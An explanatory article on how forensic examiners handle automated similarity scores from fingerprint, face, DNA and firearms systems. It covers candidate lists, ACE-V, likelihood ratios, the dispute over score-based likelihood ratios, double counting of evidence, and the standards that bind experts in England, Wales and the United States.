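# How forensic experts check and interpret automated match scores

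## How an automated match score reaches a forensic expert

Forensic comparison means judging whether two items, such as a fingerprint from a burglary and one on a police record, came from the same source. For most of the twentieth century, experts did this by eye. Programs now do much of the sorting and, in some fields, part of the judging. They compare fingerprints, faces, voices, DNA profiles and the marks a gun leaves on a spent cartridge case. For each pair, they compute a match score (or similarity score), a number for how alike the two items are by the program's own measure. The score is not the probability that the items share a source. A person has to decide how much weight to give the score, and that person may be a scientist with years of training, a police employee who runs searches, or a detective who has seen only the name the program returned.

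The automation of fingerprint searches began in the 1960s, when the FBI's criminal file held the prints of about 15 million people. One employee could classify and search only about three cards an hour against it, according to *Automated Fingerprint Identification System (AFIS)* by Moses, Higgins and colleagues. An AFIS, which replaced this work, searches a print against a database and returns the most similar records. Newer documents often say ABIS, with "biometric" in place of "fingerprint", because the same systems now hold faces and irises too.

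### From the scene to the search

Suppose a burglar leaves a partial fingerprint on a window frame. An investigator uses powder to make the mark visible, then photographs it. This mark is a latent print, which is a finger or palm mark from a scene, usually partial or distorted. It is compared with an exemplar, a print recorded on purpose, in ink or on a scanner.

Under the North Carolina State Crime Laboratory's *Technical Procedure for Friction Ridge Analysis and Comparison* (2025), an examiner (a person trained and authorised to compare forensic items and give an expert opinion) first looks at the latent print alone and judges whether it has enough detail to be worth comparing. If it does not, it is "not of value" and work on it stops. If it does, the examiner marks its features on the digital image. If nobody already known to the case is found to be the source, the print goes into the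 state's AFIS and, if that fails, the FBI's.

Before a search, someone has to encode the picture, which means turning it into data. Most systems rely on minutiae, the places where a ridge ends or splits in two. In the typical routine that Moses and colleagues describe, the program sharpens the image, reduces it to black ridges on white, and thins each ridge to a line one pixel wide. It then counts each pixel's neighbours on the line. A pixel with one neighbour is a ridge ending, and a pixel with three is a split. The program stores the position and direction of each minutia and discards those that look like dirt. Comparing two prints is then like laying a transparency of one over a paper copy of the other, and sliding and turning it until as many points as possible coincide. The similarity of the prints depends on how many points coincide, how closely they fit, how good the images are and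 which points contradict the fit.

Latent prints are often too poor in quality for the program to encode alone. In slides for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), Indovina (2009) described human help as the usual practice, and laboratories still provide for it. Under North Carolina's *Technical Procedure for the SAFIS/FBI Databases* (2026), the user picks the pattern type and the likely finger, then plots the minutiae automatically, by hand, or both. The Maine Latent Print Section advises in *Entering and Searching Prints in Case AFIS* (2024) that correct minutiae matter more than numerous ones, and leaves the choice to whoever runs the search. The score therefore depends partly on who encoded the print. Moses and colleagues note that a search can fail once and succeed when a different operator enters the same print.

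### The candidate list

The search returns a candidate list, which ranks the most similar records and gives a score for each. In one round of tests on vendors' software, NIST had each program list its top 50 candidates, but working laboratories choose the length of their own lists. OSAC's *Best Practice Recommendations for the Use of Automated Biometric Identification Systems (ABIS)* (2026), a proposed standard from the US committees that draft guidance for forensic laboratories, treats that choice as a trade-off between the success rate of searches and the staff time they take.

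The record at rank 1 is the one that the program found most similar to the latent print. Unless the agency has set a minimum score, there will be a rank 1 even if the burglar has never had a fingerprint taken. Researchers call a pair mated when both items come from the same source and nonmated when they come from different sources. A nonmated pair that looks very alike is a close non-match. If the latent print and its top candidate are nonmated, they may well be a close non-match, because the program has picked the best resemblance out of what may be millions of people. OSAC warns that misleading resemblances become more likely as the database grows, especially when the latent print is poor or has few features.

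Some software labels results as well as scoring them. Maine's laboratory uses Case AFIS, a program from the vendor IDEMIA that searches latent prints only against people already linked to a case. It marks any result that scores above 3500 with a green tick and the word "IDENT", and results below that with "NON-IDENT". The Maine Latent Print Section tells its staff that this is "a relatively arbitrary threshold" and that an examiner must check every result by eye, whatever its label.

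If nobody on the list fits, the examiner records a "no hit" or "non-ident". In North Carolina, the system then keeps the print and continues to search for a match. A no hit is a weaker finding than an exclusion because the person who left the print may have no record, a smudged one, or one that ranked just below the list's cutoff. OSAC wants laboratories to explain any such difference between decisions made in the system and ordinary conclusions.

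### From candidate to signed opinion

Suppose the person at rank 3 looks promising. The examiner now follows a method called ACE-V (analysis, comparison, evaluation and verification), although the analysis is already done.

In analysis, the examiner studies the latent print by itself, noting which features it shows, what surface it was on, and where pressure or movement has distorted it. The North Carolina laboratory requires examiners to finish this before they start comparing. Otherwise, an examiner who has the exemplar in view may begin to see its features in a blurred latent print. In comparison, the examiner puts the two prints side by side and looks for the same features in the same relative positions. In evaluation, the examiner decides whether the agreement or disagreement is enough for a conclusion. American examiners have no fixed number of points to reach, as the National Academies'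 *Reference Guide on Forensic Feature Comparison Evidence* (2025) explains for judges. They also decide whether an apparent difference is real or an effect of distortion.

For verification, a second examiner repeats the first three steps. The verification is blind if the second examiner does not know what the first concluded. Laboratories vary a good deal in how they carry out ACE-V. OSAC's *Friction Ridge Process Map* (2019) charts several of these ways without endorsing them all.

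The US Justice Department gives its examiners three conclusions to choose from:

- **Identification:** in the examiner's opinion the two prints came from the same source. The findings support this extremely strongly, and support different sources extremely weakly.
- **Exclusion:** in the examiner's opinion the prints came from different sources, with the support running the other way.
- **Inconclusive:** there is too little detail, or too little clarity, to reach either.

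"No value" is a separate outcome because the examiner reaches it before any comparison. Laboratories draw the boundaries between outcomes differently. North Carolina limits "inconclusive" to cases where the exemplars lack detail, but the Justice Department does not. Some proposals would add categories. OSAC's proposed *Standard for Friction Ridge Examination Conclusions* (2018) had five, with "support for same source" and "support for different sources" on either side of the middle one. A 2023 draft by ASB, the standards board of the American Academy of Forensic Sciences, included "Inconclusive with Similarities". One laboratory could therefore report a pair as inconclusive while another reports it as mild support for a common source, which makes their error rates hard to compare.

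The next step is the report. OSAC's proposed *Standard for Reporting Results from Friction Ridge Examinations* (2020) would require it to identify the exemplar and give its origin, such as a digital repository, so a careful reader may be able to tell that a database search came first. The score and rank belong in the search records, which OSAC would have laboratories keep in the case notes or in the system itself.

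### A lead, or a measure of strength

The examiner used the score for the print on the window frame only to decide where to look, and based the opinion in the report on the ridges. A score used this way is a lead that a person must confirm by other means. The National Academies note that fingerprint search systems are not designed to prove that a particular pair of prints shares a source.

In the other use, the score, or a number derived from it, goes into the report as a statement of how strong the evidence is. This is usually a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the findings are if the items share a source than if they do not. Converting raw scores to likelihood ratios of the right size requires calibration on pairs whose true source is known.

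DNA mixtures are the clearest example of this second use. A sample from under a victim's fingernail may contain DNA from several people that an analyst cannot separate by hand. The analyst gives the measured profile to a program such as STRmix or TrueAllele, which calculates how probable that profile would be if the suspect had contributed to it and if the suspect had not, and reports the ratio of the two probabilities. A fingerprint examiner can look at the candidate print and reject the software's match, but an analyst often cannot make a similar independent judgment about a complex mixture. The analyst can check what went into the program and whether the result is plausible, but cannot redo the calculation by eye.

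Police use face searches to find leads. The program converts each face into a numerical template and scores it against stored templates. According to POST, the UK Parliament's science and technology office, British police compare stills from security cameras with more than 16.5 million facial records in the Police National Database. The system lists the most similar images, an operator verifies any match, and the result goes to the investigating officer. Live systems, which scan people as they walk past a camera, use a threshold on a scale from 0 to 1. Some forces set it at 0.6 and ignore lower scores. When a score is above the threshold, the system alerts nearby officers, who decide what to do. A forensic examiner need not be involved at any stage. The National Academies reported that no American court had yet admitted the output of a face recognition program as identification evidence at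 trial.

Cartridge cases follow a path closer to that of fingerprints. A technician photographs the base of the fired case, where the gun has left its marks, and a database ranks the stored images by similarity. A firearms examiner then puts the actual cases under a comparison microscope. Detectives may hear about the possible link before this examination.

American investigators use speaker recognition on recordings such as hoax distress calls at sea, but the results rarely reach criminal trials in the United States. Some laboratories in other countries calibrate the scores and report a likelihood ratio to the court.

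### Examiner, operator, detective

A reviewer is anyone, trained or not, who judges a system's output. Treating all reviewers as examiners causes a lot of confusion.

Examiners are specialists. The North Carolina State Crime Laboratory's training programme has separate tracks for comparing prints, for developing them with chemicals and other processes, and for verifications connected with the DNA database (*Training Friction Ridge Examination and Comparison*, 2018). At the Houston laboratory that Gardner, Kelley and Neuman (2020) studied, 17 examiners reported on latent prints in 2018. All of them held certification from the International Association for Identification, a professional body, and they had 5 to 36 years of experience.

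The search operator encodes the item, runs the search and often takes the first look at the list. The operator is sometimes the examiner, but in fingerprint units can also be a crime scene investigator or a clerk, according to Moses and colleagues. OSAC asks only that users have enough training for the tasks of their role. For an operator, that may mean training in the software and image quality rather than years of doing comparisons. In British face searches, the operator's visual check is the main expert step, and operators are specially trained for it.

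Detectives who receive the result are trained in investigation and usually see a name or a photograph without the rest of the list. If a laboratory releases a fingerprint result before an examiner has reviewed it, OSAC wants it to carry a warning that it is "not sufficient for arrests, warrants, or charges". Jurors learn of the result later and know only what witnesses tell them.

### Errors, biases and how to test for them

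A conclusion about a pair can be wrong in two ways. A false identification is a decision that a nonmated pair shares a source, and an erroneous exclusion is a decision that a mated pair comes from different sources. An inconclusive answer is neither, although researchers have not agreed on whether to count some inconclusives as errors, according to the National Academies. The search can also fail by leaving the true source off the list. The source then goes unidentified, but this is not an erroneous exclusion because nobody compared the pair.

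Two kinds of bias can lead an examiner into error. Automation bias means giving a machine's output more weight than it deserves, for example by looking harder for agreement in the rank 1 candidate than in the rank 12 candidate. Contextual bias comes from facts about the case that have no bearing on the comparison, such as a suspect's confession. Keeping those facts from the examiner is a fairly simple remedy, at least in principle. Scores are harder to deal with because they carry some information about the prints. OSAC accepts that seeing scores and ranks can make examiners more accurate as well as more biased, and leaves each laboratory to set its own policy on displaying them.

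Black-box studies are the standard way to measure how often experts err. They record experts' answers on items of known source, but not how the experts reached them. *Accuracy and Reproducibility of Latent Print Decisions on Comparisons from Searches* (2025) is a recent example, in which practising examiners compared latent prints with exemplars from searches of the FBI's database. Such a study can count false identifications, but to find out whether a score or a rank caused one, an experimenter has to change what the examiner sees.

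## What a similarity score can say about identity

Each program measures resemblance in its own way, so one might give a pair of prints a score of 93 while another gives the same pair 0.7 or 4,100. Using a score to draw a conclusion about who left a print requires knowing how often pairs whose sources are known receive a similar score, and how strong the rest of the case is.

### The likelihood ratio and Bayes' rule

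Take the latent print on the window frame and a suspect whose exemplar resembles it. The prosecution's hypothesis is that the suspect's finger left the print. The defence's hypothesis is usually that some other person's finger did, and that this person is a random member of the relevant population, meaning the people who might have left it. The likelihood ratio (LR) is then:

LR = probability of the findings if the prosecution's hypothesis is true ÷ probability of the findings if the defence's hypothesis is true

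A likelihood ratio (LR) of 1/10 supports the defence as strongly as an LR of 10 supports the prosecution, and an LR of 1 supports neither side.

Bayes' rule is the theorem that fixes how far a finding should move a belief. It is simplest in odds. Odds of 1 to 100 mean one chance in favour for every hundred against, a probability of just under 1%. In this form the rule is:

posterior odds = LR × prior odds

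The prior odds are the odds on the prosecution's hypothesis given everything except the new finding, and the posterior odds are the odds once the finding is included. According to *The Prosecutor's Fallacy and Expert Testimony* (Cuellar, 2025), the expert usually supplies the LR, and the judge or jury supplies the prior odds, because these depend on alibis, witnesses and other things outside the expert's field. A juror may multiply the two only informally. *What is the best way to present likelihood ratios?* (Morrison, Bali and colleagues, 2025) reviews the research on how best to explain the LR to jurors.

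Cuellar reports that the statisticians Lund and Iyer object to this division. They argue that Bayes' rule describes how people should update on their own likelihood ratio (LR) and doesn't justify using someone else's. They think the expert should give jurors the information they need to form their own LR, even if only a rough one.

### Turning a score into a likelihood ratio

In a score-based LR, the only finding is the score. Morrison and Enzinger (2018), in *Score based procedures for the calculation of forensic likelihood ratios*, divide the work into two stages. First, a program computes a score from the measured features of both items. Then a separate model converts the score into an LR. To build that model, a laboratory runs the program on many mated and nonmated pairs. The LR for a new score is its frequency among the mated pairs divided by its frequency among the nonmated pairs. The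 laboratory can build the model without knowing how the program works, and with commercial software it often does not know.

Few pairs will have exactly the score in question, so analysts smooth the data. One way is to fit a curve to each collection and divide the height of one curve by the height of the other. A more common way is logistic regression, which fits a straight line to the logarithm of the LR:

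log LR = α + β × score

The training pairs determine the shift α and the slope β. Barlow, Nini and Manino (2026), in *Normalisation-Based Likelihood Ratio Estimation for Forensic Authorship Verification*, explain the purpose of this calibration by analogy with weather forecasts. If a forecaster announces a 70% chance of rain on many days, it should rain on about 70% of them. If it rains on only 60%, the forecasts need recalibrating. Similarly, a reported LR of 2,000 should turn up 2,000 times as often among mated pairs as among nonmated ones. Researchers have several measures of how closely a system meets this standard.

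The training pairs should resemble the pair in the case. Two clean scans of one finger score far higher than a clean scan and a smudge from a window frame, so curves from clean scans would give the wrong LR for the smudge. Barlow and colleagues, who work on disputed texts, note that nobody has settled how close the resemblance must be. The expert has to choose, and an opposing expert can challenge the choice. Large LRs also need large collections, because they depend on scores that nonmated pairs rarely reach. If one nonmated pair in 10,000 reaches a certain score, a laboratory with 10,000 such pairs will have seen it about once.

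### A worked example

In a hypothetical example, a score near 93 (between 92.5 and 93.5) occurs in 20% of mated pairs and 0.01% of nonmated pairs. The likelihood ratio (LR) is 0.20 ÷ 0.0001, or 2,000.

Suppose first that detectives already had a suspect and that, based on the other evidence, the odds that he left the print are 1 to 100. Multiplying those odds by the likelihood ratio of 2,000 gives posterior odds of 20 to 1, or a probability of about 95%.

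Now suppose that there is no suspect, and the police search a database of a million people. Assume for simplicity that the person who left the print is in the database and that everyone in it is equally likely to be that person. About 0.01% of the innocent people, or 100 of them, will score near 93 by coincidence, while the person who left the print has only a 20% chance of scoring near 93. Before anyone looks at the other scores, the odds that any one person with that score left the print are therefore about 0.2 to 100, or 1 to 500. Bayes' rule gives the same answer, since the likelihood ratio of 2,000 times the prior odds of 1/999,999 is about 1/500.

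| Situation before the score | Prior odds | LR | Posterior odds | Probability that this person left the print |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The case is evenly balanced | 1 to 1 | 2,000 | 2,000 to 1 | 99.95% |
| Other evidence points weakly to a suspect | 1 to 100 | 2,000 | 20 to 1 | 95% |
| Any of a million people, equally likely | about 1 to 1,000,000 | 2,000 | about 1 to 500 | 0.2% |

The same score corresponds to a 0.2% probability of a common source in one situation and 99.95% in another, so a "93% match" does not mean a 93% chance of a common source.

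The size of the database affects the prior odds. With two million people instead of one million, about 200 innocent people would score near 93 and the odds for each would halve, but the LR would still be 2,000. Other evidence can raise the odds by more than a larger database lowers them. If one of the hundred lives next door to the burgled house and has the stolen watch, the prior odds for that person are much higher than one in a million.

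A real search also returns other people's scores, which change the odds too. The person who scored 93 becomes a worse candidate if someone else in the database scored 98, and a much better one if everyone else scored far lower. The odds also depend on the assumption that the burglar is in the database. If he might not be, each person on the list is less likely to be the burglar.

### The prosecutor's fallacy

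In the example, an expert can correctly say, "This score is 2,000 times more probable if the defendant left the print than if someone else did." It would be wrong to say, "It is 2,000 times more probable that the defendant left the print than that someone else did." Inferring the second statement from the first is the prosecutor's fallacy. The older form of the fallacy is confusing the probability of the evidence if the defendant is innocent with the probability that the defendant is innocent given the evidence. For experts who report LRs, Cuellar restates it as mistaking the LR for the posterior odds. The two are equal only when the prior odds are 1 to 1, as in the top row of the table.

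Cuellar illustrates the fallacy with a purse-snatcher in a city of two million. A witness sees that the thief has red hair and brown eyes, a combination that 200 residents have. The police charge a man who fits the description and lives near the scene. But 199 other residents fit it just as well, so the one-in-10,000 chance that a random resident would fit is weaker evidence against him than it sounds.

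A second, numerical example is adapted from a real murder case. The victim's jacket was missing a zipper pull tab, and a year later police found a tab of the same type in the defendant's yard. A store employee had ordered five million such zippers for the state. To calculate an LR, Cuellar had to guess how many tabs of other types there were, and assumed 100 times as many. About 1% of tabs would then match the jacket by chance, which gives an LR of 101. But only one of the 505 million tabs came from the jacket, so the prior odds that the tab in the yard is the missing one are about 1 to 505 million, and the posterior odds are about 1 to 5 million.

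In this set-up the guess affects only the LR, though Cuellar warns that it could affect both the LR and the posterior odds. A larger guess raises the LR and lowers the prior odds by the same factor, so the posterior odds stay at 1 to 5 million whatever the guess. A juror who heard only the LR of 101 would be hearing a number that depends on guesswork.

Expressing a likelihood ratio (LR) in words does not remove the problem. Under the European guideline that Cuellar cites, an expert would describe an LR of 5,000 as "strong" support for a common source, but in the search of a million people, the same LR would leave the odds of a common source at 1 to 200.

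### Similarity and typicality

The calculation so far treats all pairs that score 93 alike, although some are stronger evidence than others. Neumann and Ausdemore (2019), in *Defence Against the Modern Arts*, give the example of a bloodstain whose type matches the suspect's. If both are AB negative, a type that fewer than 1% of people have, the LR is over 100. If both are O positive, the type of about 40% of people, the LR is only about 2.5. A program that records only whether the types match gives both pairs the same score, and no later calculation from that score alone can recover the difference. The score reflects the similarity of the two samples but not their typicality, which is how common the observed features are in the relevant population.

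The same can happen with fingerprints. Suppose, again with invented figures, that half of all latent prints show a common arrangement of ridges and half show an unusual one. With either arrangement, 20% of mated pairs score near 93. Among nonmated pairs, 0.016% score near 93 when the latent print has the common arrangement, but only 0.004% do when it has the unusual one. The LR is therefore 1,250 for the common arrangement and 5,000 for the unusual one. A laboratory that pools all its pairs will find the average nonmated rate, 0.01%, and report an LR of 2,000 for both arrangements.

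Morrison and Enzinger measured the effect in a simulation where they knew the true LRs. Each source had its own average on some measurement. These averages had a standard deviation of 2 around zero, and repeated measurements of one source had a standard deviation of 1 around that source's average. They compared an ordinary source with an average of 0 and an unusual one with an average of 2. When the questioned item measures exactly the same as the source's average, their formula gives a true LR of about 2.2 for the ordinary source and 3.3 for the unusual one. When they calculated LRs from similarity alone, the curve for one source was a shifted copy of the curve for the other, so an exact match gave the same LR for both. For the unusual source, similarity peaks at 2 but the true LR peaks at 2.5, because a value slightly above the source's average is also further from the averages of most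 other sources.

They conclude that the score must include typicality, because calibration can't add it afterward. In their preferred method, the program divides the similarity of the two items by a measure of how common the questioned item's features are, and the analyst calibrates the result. In the simulation, this method produced LRs much closer to the true values than similarity alone did. Many voice comparison systems already work this way.

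According to Morrison and Enzinger, a court wants to know how probable these particular features are if the known source produced them, and how probable they are if a random source did. With a similarity-only score, one instead compares how probable this degree of resemblance is for two items from one random source and for two items from two random sources. A defender of similarity scores might reply that these LRs are correct answers to a different question. Morrison and Enzinger anticipate this reply and regard changing the question as a way of hiding the fault.

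### The dispute over score-based likelihood ratios

Neumann and Ausdemore extend the criticism to all score-based LRs. They distinguish a common-source question (did the same finger, no matter whose, leave both of these prints?) from a specific-source question (did this suspect's finger leave this print?). Trials nearly always concern the specific-source question, but score curves that a laboratory derived from other people's prints apply to the common-source one. In simulations of 1,000 pairs at a time, Neumann and Ausdemore compared LRs from such curves with specific-source LRs. The score-based LRs were unpredictably too high or too low, with a marked tendency to be too high, which could make evidence that favors an innocent suspect look like evidence of guilt.

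An analyst can try to fit the curves to the case by choosing which nonmated pairs to count. Tang and Ommen (2022), in *Statistical Infrastructure for the Use of Error Rate Studies*, set out the options for estimating how often an innocent person's print would pass as a match, and they allow AFIS scores as the measure of resemblance:

- **Trace-anchored:** compare the actual latent print with exemplars from many other people.
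- **Source-anchored:** compare the suspect's exemplar with prints from other people that are about as poor as the latent print.
- **General match:** compare other people's prints with each other, and use neither item from the case.

The trace-anchored comparison is close to what a database search already does, and it partly accounts for typicality, since a latent print with common features will get high scores against many strangers' prints. But a likelihood ratio (LR) also needs scores for mated pairs, and nobody can collect more prints from the unknown person who left the mark. Analysts have therefore used trace-anchored scores in the denominator and scores from the suspect's own prints in the numerator. Neumann and Ausdemore reject this because the numerator and denominator no longer concern the same evidence. Morrison and Enzinger tried a version of it, and its results were further from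 the true LRs than those of their preferred method.

Anchoring both halves on the suspect has another defect, which Neumann and Ausdemore call incoherence. Suppose only A or B can have left the mark. The evidence should favour the same person, and by the same amount, whether the analyst starts from A's print or B's. With anchored scores, the curves built around each person's print can instead favour the other person.

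They conclude that "none of the score-based models proposed to date" can replace the LR that a court needs, though some may be useful for making decisions with known error rates. Neumann had criticized FRStat, a program for fingerprint comparisons, just as severely in an earlier paper of the same series, also called *Defence Against the Modern Arts* (2019). For a score of 93, FRStat uses the tails of the two curves, roughly the share of mated pairs that score 93 or less and the share of nonmated pairs that score 93 or more. It does not divide the share of mated pairs that score near 93 by the share of nonmated pairs that do. Its developers state that the result is not an LR. In 1,000 simulations the result never converged to an LR, and the two numbers can fall on opposite sides of 1, so an expert who reported FRStat's result as an LR could end up supporting the wrong side.

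Defenders of scores accept much of this arithmetic but reject the conclusion. Boonstra, Meester and Slooten (2024), in *Common or specific source, features or scores*, prove that correctly updating on new information never raises the expected loss of the best available decision and usually lowers it. A score contains some, but not all, of the information in the ridges. They argue that the LR for a score is the correct LR for that score, and that Neumann and Ausdemore are mistaken to treat its difference from an LR based on more information as an error.

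Vergeer (2026), in *From specific-source feature-based to common-source score-based likelihood-ratio systems*, which first appeared in 2023, reaches a similar view and also addresses the objection about the wrong question. Suppose a suspect, Mr X, has the same DNA profile as a stain, and a fraction γ of the population has that profile. In the specific-source calculation, he is certain to have the profile under both hypotheses, so the LR is 1/γ × 1/1. The common-source calculation treats him as a random person, so the LR is 1/γ × γ/γ, which gives the same result. Vergeer argues that knowing who Mr X is does not mean knowing his profile before the laboratory measures it. One may therefore treat his features as a random draw from the population even when he is the named defendant. Where measurements vary from one occasion to the next, as with fingerprints, the two calculations can give different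 numbers, but Vergeer holds that both are still useful.

Vergeer then ranks the methods by how good the resulting probabilities are on average. Specific-source methods that model the features directly rank highest and are the hardest to build, while common-source scores rank lowest and are the easiest to build. All of the methods do better than using the prior odds alone.

That last result is about averages, and it assumes, as Vergeer states, that the system is well calibrated. In the invented example, a laboratory could test its LR of 2,000 on thousands of pairs and find it exactly right. An expert could then defend 2,000 as the value of the score, but not as the value of the fingerprint, because a defendant whose finger has the common arrangement of ridges could still object that the correct figure for prints like his is 1,250. By Boonstra and colleagues' own theorem, a court would decide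 better with this information than without it.

Garton, Ommen and Carriquiry (2020) defend score-based likelihood ratios (LRs), with reservations, in *Score-based likelihood ratios to evaluate forensic pattern evidence*. In a very simple model, with one measurement per item and the squared difference as the score, they found a possible pair of items for which the full LR was about 3 × 10¹⁹ times the score-based one. One LR can also support a common source while the other supports different sources, and nobody can tell from the score when this has happened. But such pairs are rare. In simulations, the two LRs fell in the same broad band, such as "moderate" or "strong", in 69% to 99% of cases, depending on the settings. For the kind of score they studied, the score-based LR also tends to be closer to 1, so it is usually the more cautious figure.

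They also prove limits on how far the score-based LR can differ from the full LR. If two prints share a source and the score-based LR is 2,000, there is at least a 90% chance that the full LR is 200 or more. If the prints do not share a source, the proof gives no useful lower limit for a high score. They answer that innocent people rarely get high scores and that a laboratory can check how rarely. This is reassuring when the police had a suspect before they ran the comparison. It is much less reassuring after a search of a million records, because if one innocent person in 10,000 gets a high score, the search will find about a hundred of them.

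### Newer work on calibration and features

Morrison (2025), in *Taking account of typicality in calculation of likelihood ratios*, still argues that nobody should use methods that ignore typicality, and shows that converting measurements to percentile ranks before scoring them does not solve the problem. Morrison recommends common-source methods that model the features, because a laboratory seldom has enough material from one suspect to build a specific-source model. This is the opposite of Neumann and Ausdemore's advice but close to Vergeer's, since Vergeer's ranking singles out common-source models of features as performing well without needing too much data. Morrison and Vergeer largely agree on the kind of model a laboratory should ideally build, but they differ on whether it may use similarity scores until it has built one.

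The obstacle is that features are hard to model. In a fingerprint with a dozen minutiae, each has a position, a direction and a type, and no simple formula describes how these vary together across people. Chemical measurements are easier to model, and there the gap is closing. Vergeer (2026), in *Feature-Based Likelihood Ratios for Forensic Science*, used measurements of 18 elements, relative to silicon, in 1,053 pieces of glass from Dutch casework. The standard model assumes that the measurements follow bell curves, which is not quite true, and its raw LRs are badly off. Vergeer trained the same kind of model as a neural network, adjusting its settings to improve the LRs directly. On a common measure of error, where 0 is perfect and 1 is no better than having no evidence, the best version scored 0.034, compared with 0.15 for an earlier feature-based system on similar glass. The Dutch institute's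 existing system, which calibrates its output afterwards, still did better, at 0.022.

That existing system starts from a model of features, but its last step calibrates the output, so the result is no longer simply similarity divided by typicality. Vergeer would like to keep that interpretation but concedes that any well-calibrated number is good enough for making decisions.

The glass results matter for database searches. In a typical run, using the new model's LRs was better than using no evidence at most prior odds, but worse at prior odds of about 1 to 1,000 and below. The largest LRs were too large, and when the prior odds are very low, a few pairs wrongly given huge LRs account for most of the error. The test sets were small, and the results may not carry over to fingerprints. But a search of a million records starts at prior odds of about 1 to 1,000,000, so it depends on very large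 LRs, the part of the scale for which a laboratory has the least data.

Barlow and colleagues have tried to do without separate calibration data. Their program compares a disputed text with a suspect's writing and with texts by other people. Its raw output already has the form of an LR, though usually an exaggerated one, so they shrink it by a formula that allows for the length and repetitiveness of the text. Across 15 collections of texts, from emails to academic papers, the better of their two formulas beat logistic regression in about 45% of tests, and in more than half of the rest it came within 5%. This would help when, for example, no one can find texts similar to a threatening letter. It works because the program accounts for typicality from the start, so it offers little to a laboratory with a fingerprint matcher whose inner workings are secret. In the ranking paper, Vergeer notes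 that it is often unknown whether or how neural network scores account for rarity.

### Counting the same evidence twice

Suppose that a score gives an LR of 2,000, and that an examiner then compares the same two prints and reports an identification. Suppose also that, in tests, the examiner reports an identification for 80% of mated pairs and 0.8% of nonmated pairs, so the opinion has an LR of 100. (These figures are also invented.) Multiplying the two LRs and telling the court that the evidence is worth 200,000 could overstate its strength, because both LRs come from the same two prints and may not be independent.

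Multiplication would be right if the examiner's opinion and the score were independent, meaning that the examiner's error rate didn't vary with the score among either nonmated or mated pairs. But the examiner and the program use the same ridges, so a stranger's print that the program wrongly scores high is likely to be hard for the examiner too. And if the examiner saw the score first, the opinion may be partly based on it.

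The correct calculation is:

combined LR = LR of the score × LR of the opinion among pairs with that score

If, among pairs that score near 93, the examiner declares an identification for 90% of the mated ones and 18% of the nonmated ones, the second LR is 5. The combined LR is then 10,000, a twentieth of the tempting figure of 200,000. With prior odds of 1 to 100, the posterior odds are 100 to 1 instead of 2,000 to 1. After the search of a million people, they are about 1 to 100 instead of 1 to 5. If the examiner always agrees with a high score, the examiner's decision adds no evidence, and the combined LR is 2,000 however confident the testimony.

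Wrongly assuming independence has caused trouble in court before. Cuellar recounts the English case of Sally Clark, who was charged with murdering her two infant sons. An expert took the chance of one sudden infant death, 1 in 8,500, and squared it to get about 1 in 73 million for two. Squaring is valid only if the first death in a family has no bearing on the risk of a second. Cuellar leaves open how jurors should combine LRs from several experts. To combine a score with an examiner's opinion about the same two prints, an expert needs the LR of the opinion among pairs with similar scores, which a laboratory can find only by testing examiners on such pairs. Without that test, an expert can report the score's LR or the examiner's opinion, but has no sound basis for multiplying them.

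Double counting can also enter through the prior odds. A detective who suspects a man only because the search returned his name has already used the score. If the prosecutor then treats that suspicion as separate evidence, sets the prior odds at 1 to 100 and multiplies by 2,000, the prosecutor has counted the score twice. The resulting odds are 20 to 1, but they would be 1 to 500 without the detective's suspicion.

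## What experts must check before they write an opinion

The value of an examiner's opinion depends partly on what the examiner knew when forming it, and the value of a score depends on whether anyone has tested the program that produced it on similar items. Several standards, codes and laws now require or advise experts to check both. Only some of these are legally binding, and a laboratory can decline to follow the rest.

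### Which documents bind an expert

England and Wales have the firmest rules. Parliament has approved the Forensic Science Regulator's *Code of Practice* (2025), and the current version took effect on 2 October 2025. The code uses "shall" for requirements and "should" for recommendations. It covers anyone who carries out a listed activity, whether they are a laboratory scientist or a police officer who compares fingerprints. If someone's work seems to put an investigation or trial at substantial risk, the Regulator can demand documents, issue a compliance notice or ask a court for an injunction.

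The list includes fingerprint comparison, DNA analysis and firearms examination. The code does not currently apply to speech analysis or to running a forensic database service, and the list has no separate entry for face comparison. The Criminal Procedure Rules, which are separate court rules, require every expert to explain why an opinion is reliable enough to admit as evidence and to disclose anything that might undermine it.

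The Forensic Science Regulator also issues guidance on interpreting and communicating findings, including *Forensic science activities* (2026). A laboratory may take a different approach, but must then be able to show how it meets the code.

The main international standard is ISO 21043, *Forensic sciences*, a five-part series that covers each stage from the scene to the courtroom. Part 4 (2025) deals with interpretation, and Part 5 with reports and testimony. ISO standards are voluntary unless a law, a contract or an accreditation body requires them. The code for England and Wales requires older standards for laboratories and inspection bodies, but not ISO 21043. The word "shall" in ISO 21043 therefore binds only a laboratory that has agreed to follow it.

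The United States has no equivalent of the Regulator. OSAC's documents are voluntary, the Justice Department's rules bind its own examiners, and each laboratory's procedures bind its staff.

### Fitting the print to the program

A latent print with enough detail for an examiner may not have enough for an automated fingerprint identification system (AFIS). The Forensic Science Regulator's *Consultation draft of specific requirements to support FSA-MTP101 friction ridge detail* (2024) would have required laboratories to know what kinds of print their AFIS tends to miss, how its automatic encoding compares with encoding by hand, and how often it returns the right person. Laboratories would also have needed a plan for searching again after a negative result and a way to manage the risk from software updates.

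That draft was open to change. UKAS's *Forensic Science Regulator Code of Practice* explains that the adopted code has its own chapter on fingerprint comparison, and that UKAS, the accreditation body, is handling the move to it separately.

When comparing faces, the examiner checks the images' resolution, lighting, camera angle and lens distortion, and looks for anything that covers part of the face. The Facial Identification Scientific Working Group (FISWG), whose guidelines are voluntary, separates three tasks: quick assessment, as at a border gate; review, as when an operator goes through a candidate list; and full examination for court. For full examination, it recommends using a checklist to compare the faces feature by feature, including ears, nose, scars and moles. It advises against relying on distances measured on photographs, because camera position and facial expression change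 them.

Experts must next check that the method has been validated, meaning tested on items of known source in conditions like those of the case. ISO requires methods to be documented and suitable for their use, but only recommends that validation studies support them. The Regulator's stricter draft would have required laboratories to test their methods, and any AFIS, on prints of known source whose quality was typical of casework.

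Swofford and Champod (2021), in *Implementation of algorithms in pattern & impression evidence*, add that a laboratory should repeat some of the testing with its own staff and procedures. They call this verification, though fingerprint examiners use that word for the second examiner's check. They also say that test items should be separate from any data used to train the program, and that staff should be able to explain what the program measures and how its output varies with the input.

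Suppose that the program's makers tested it only on latent prints with at least 12 minutiae, and the print from the window frame has seven. The program will still return a score. An examiner can use the score as a lead, because they will still compare the ridges before reaching a conclusion, but nobody has the data to convert it into a likelihood ratio (LR) for such a print.

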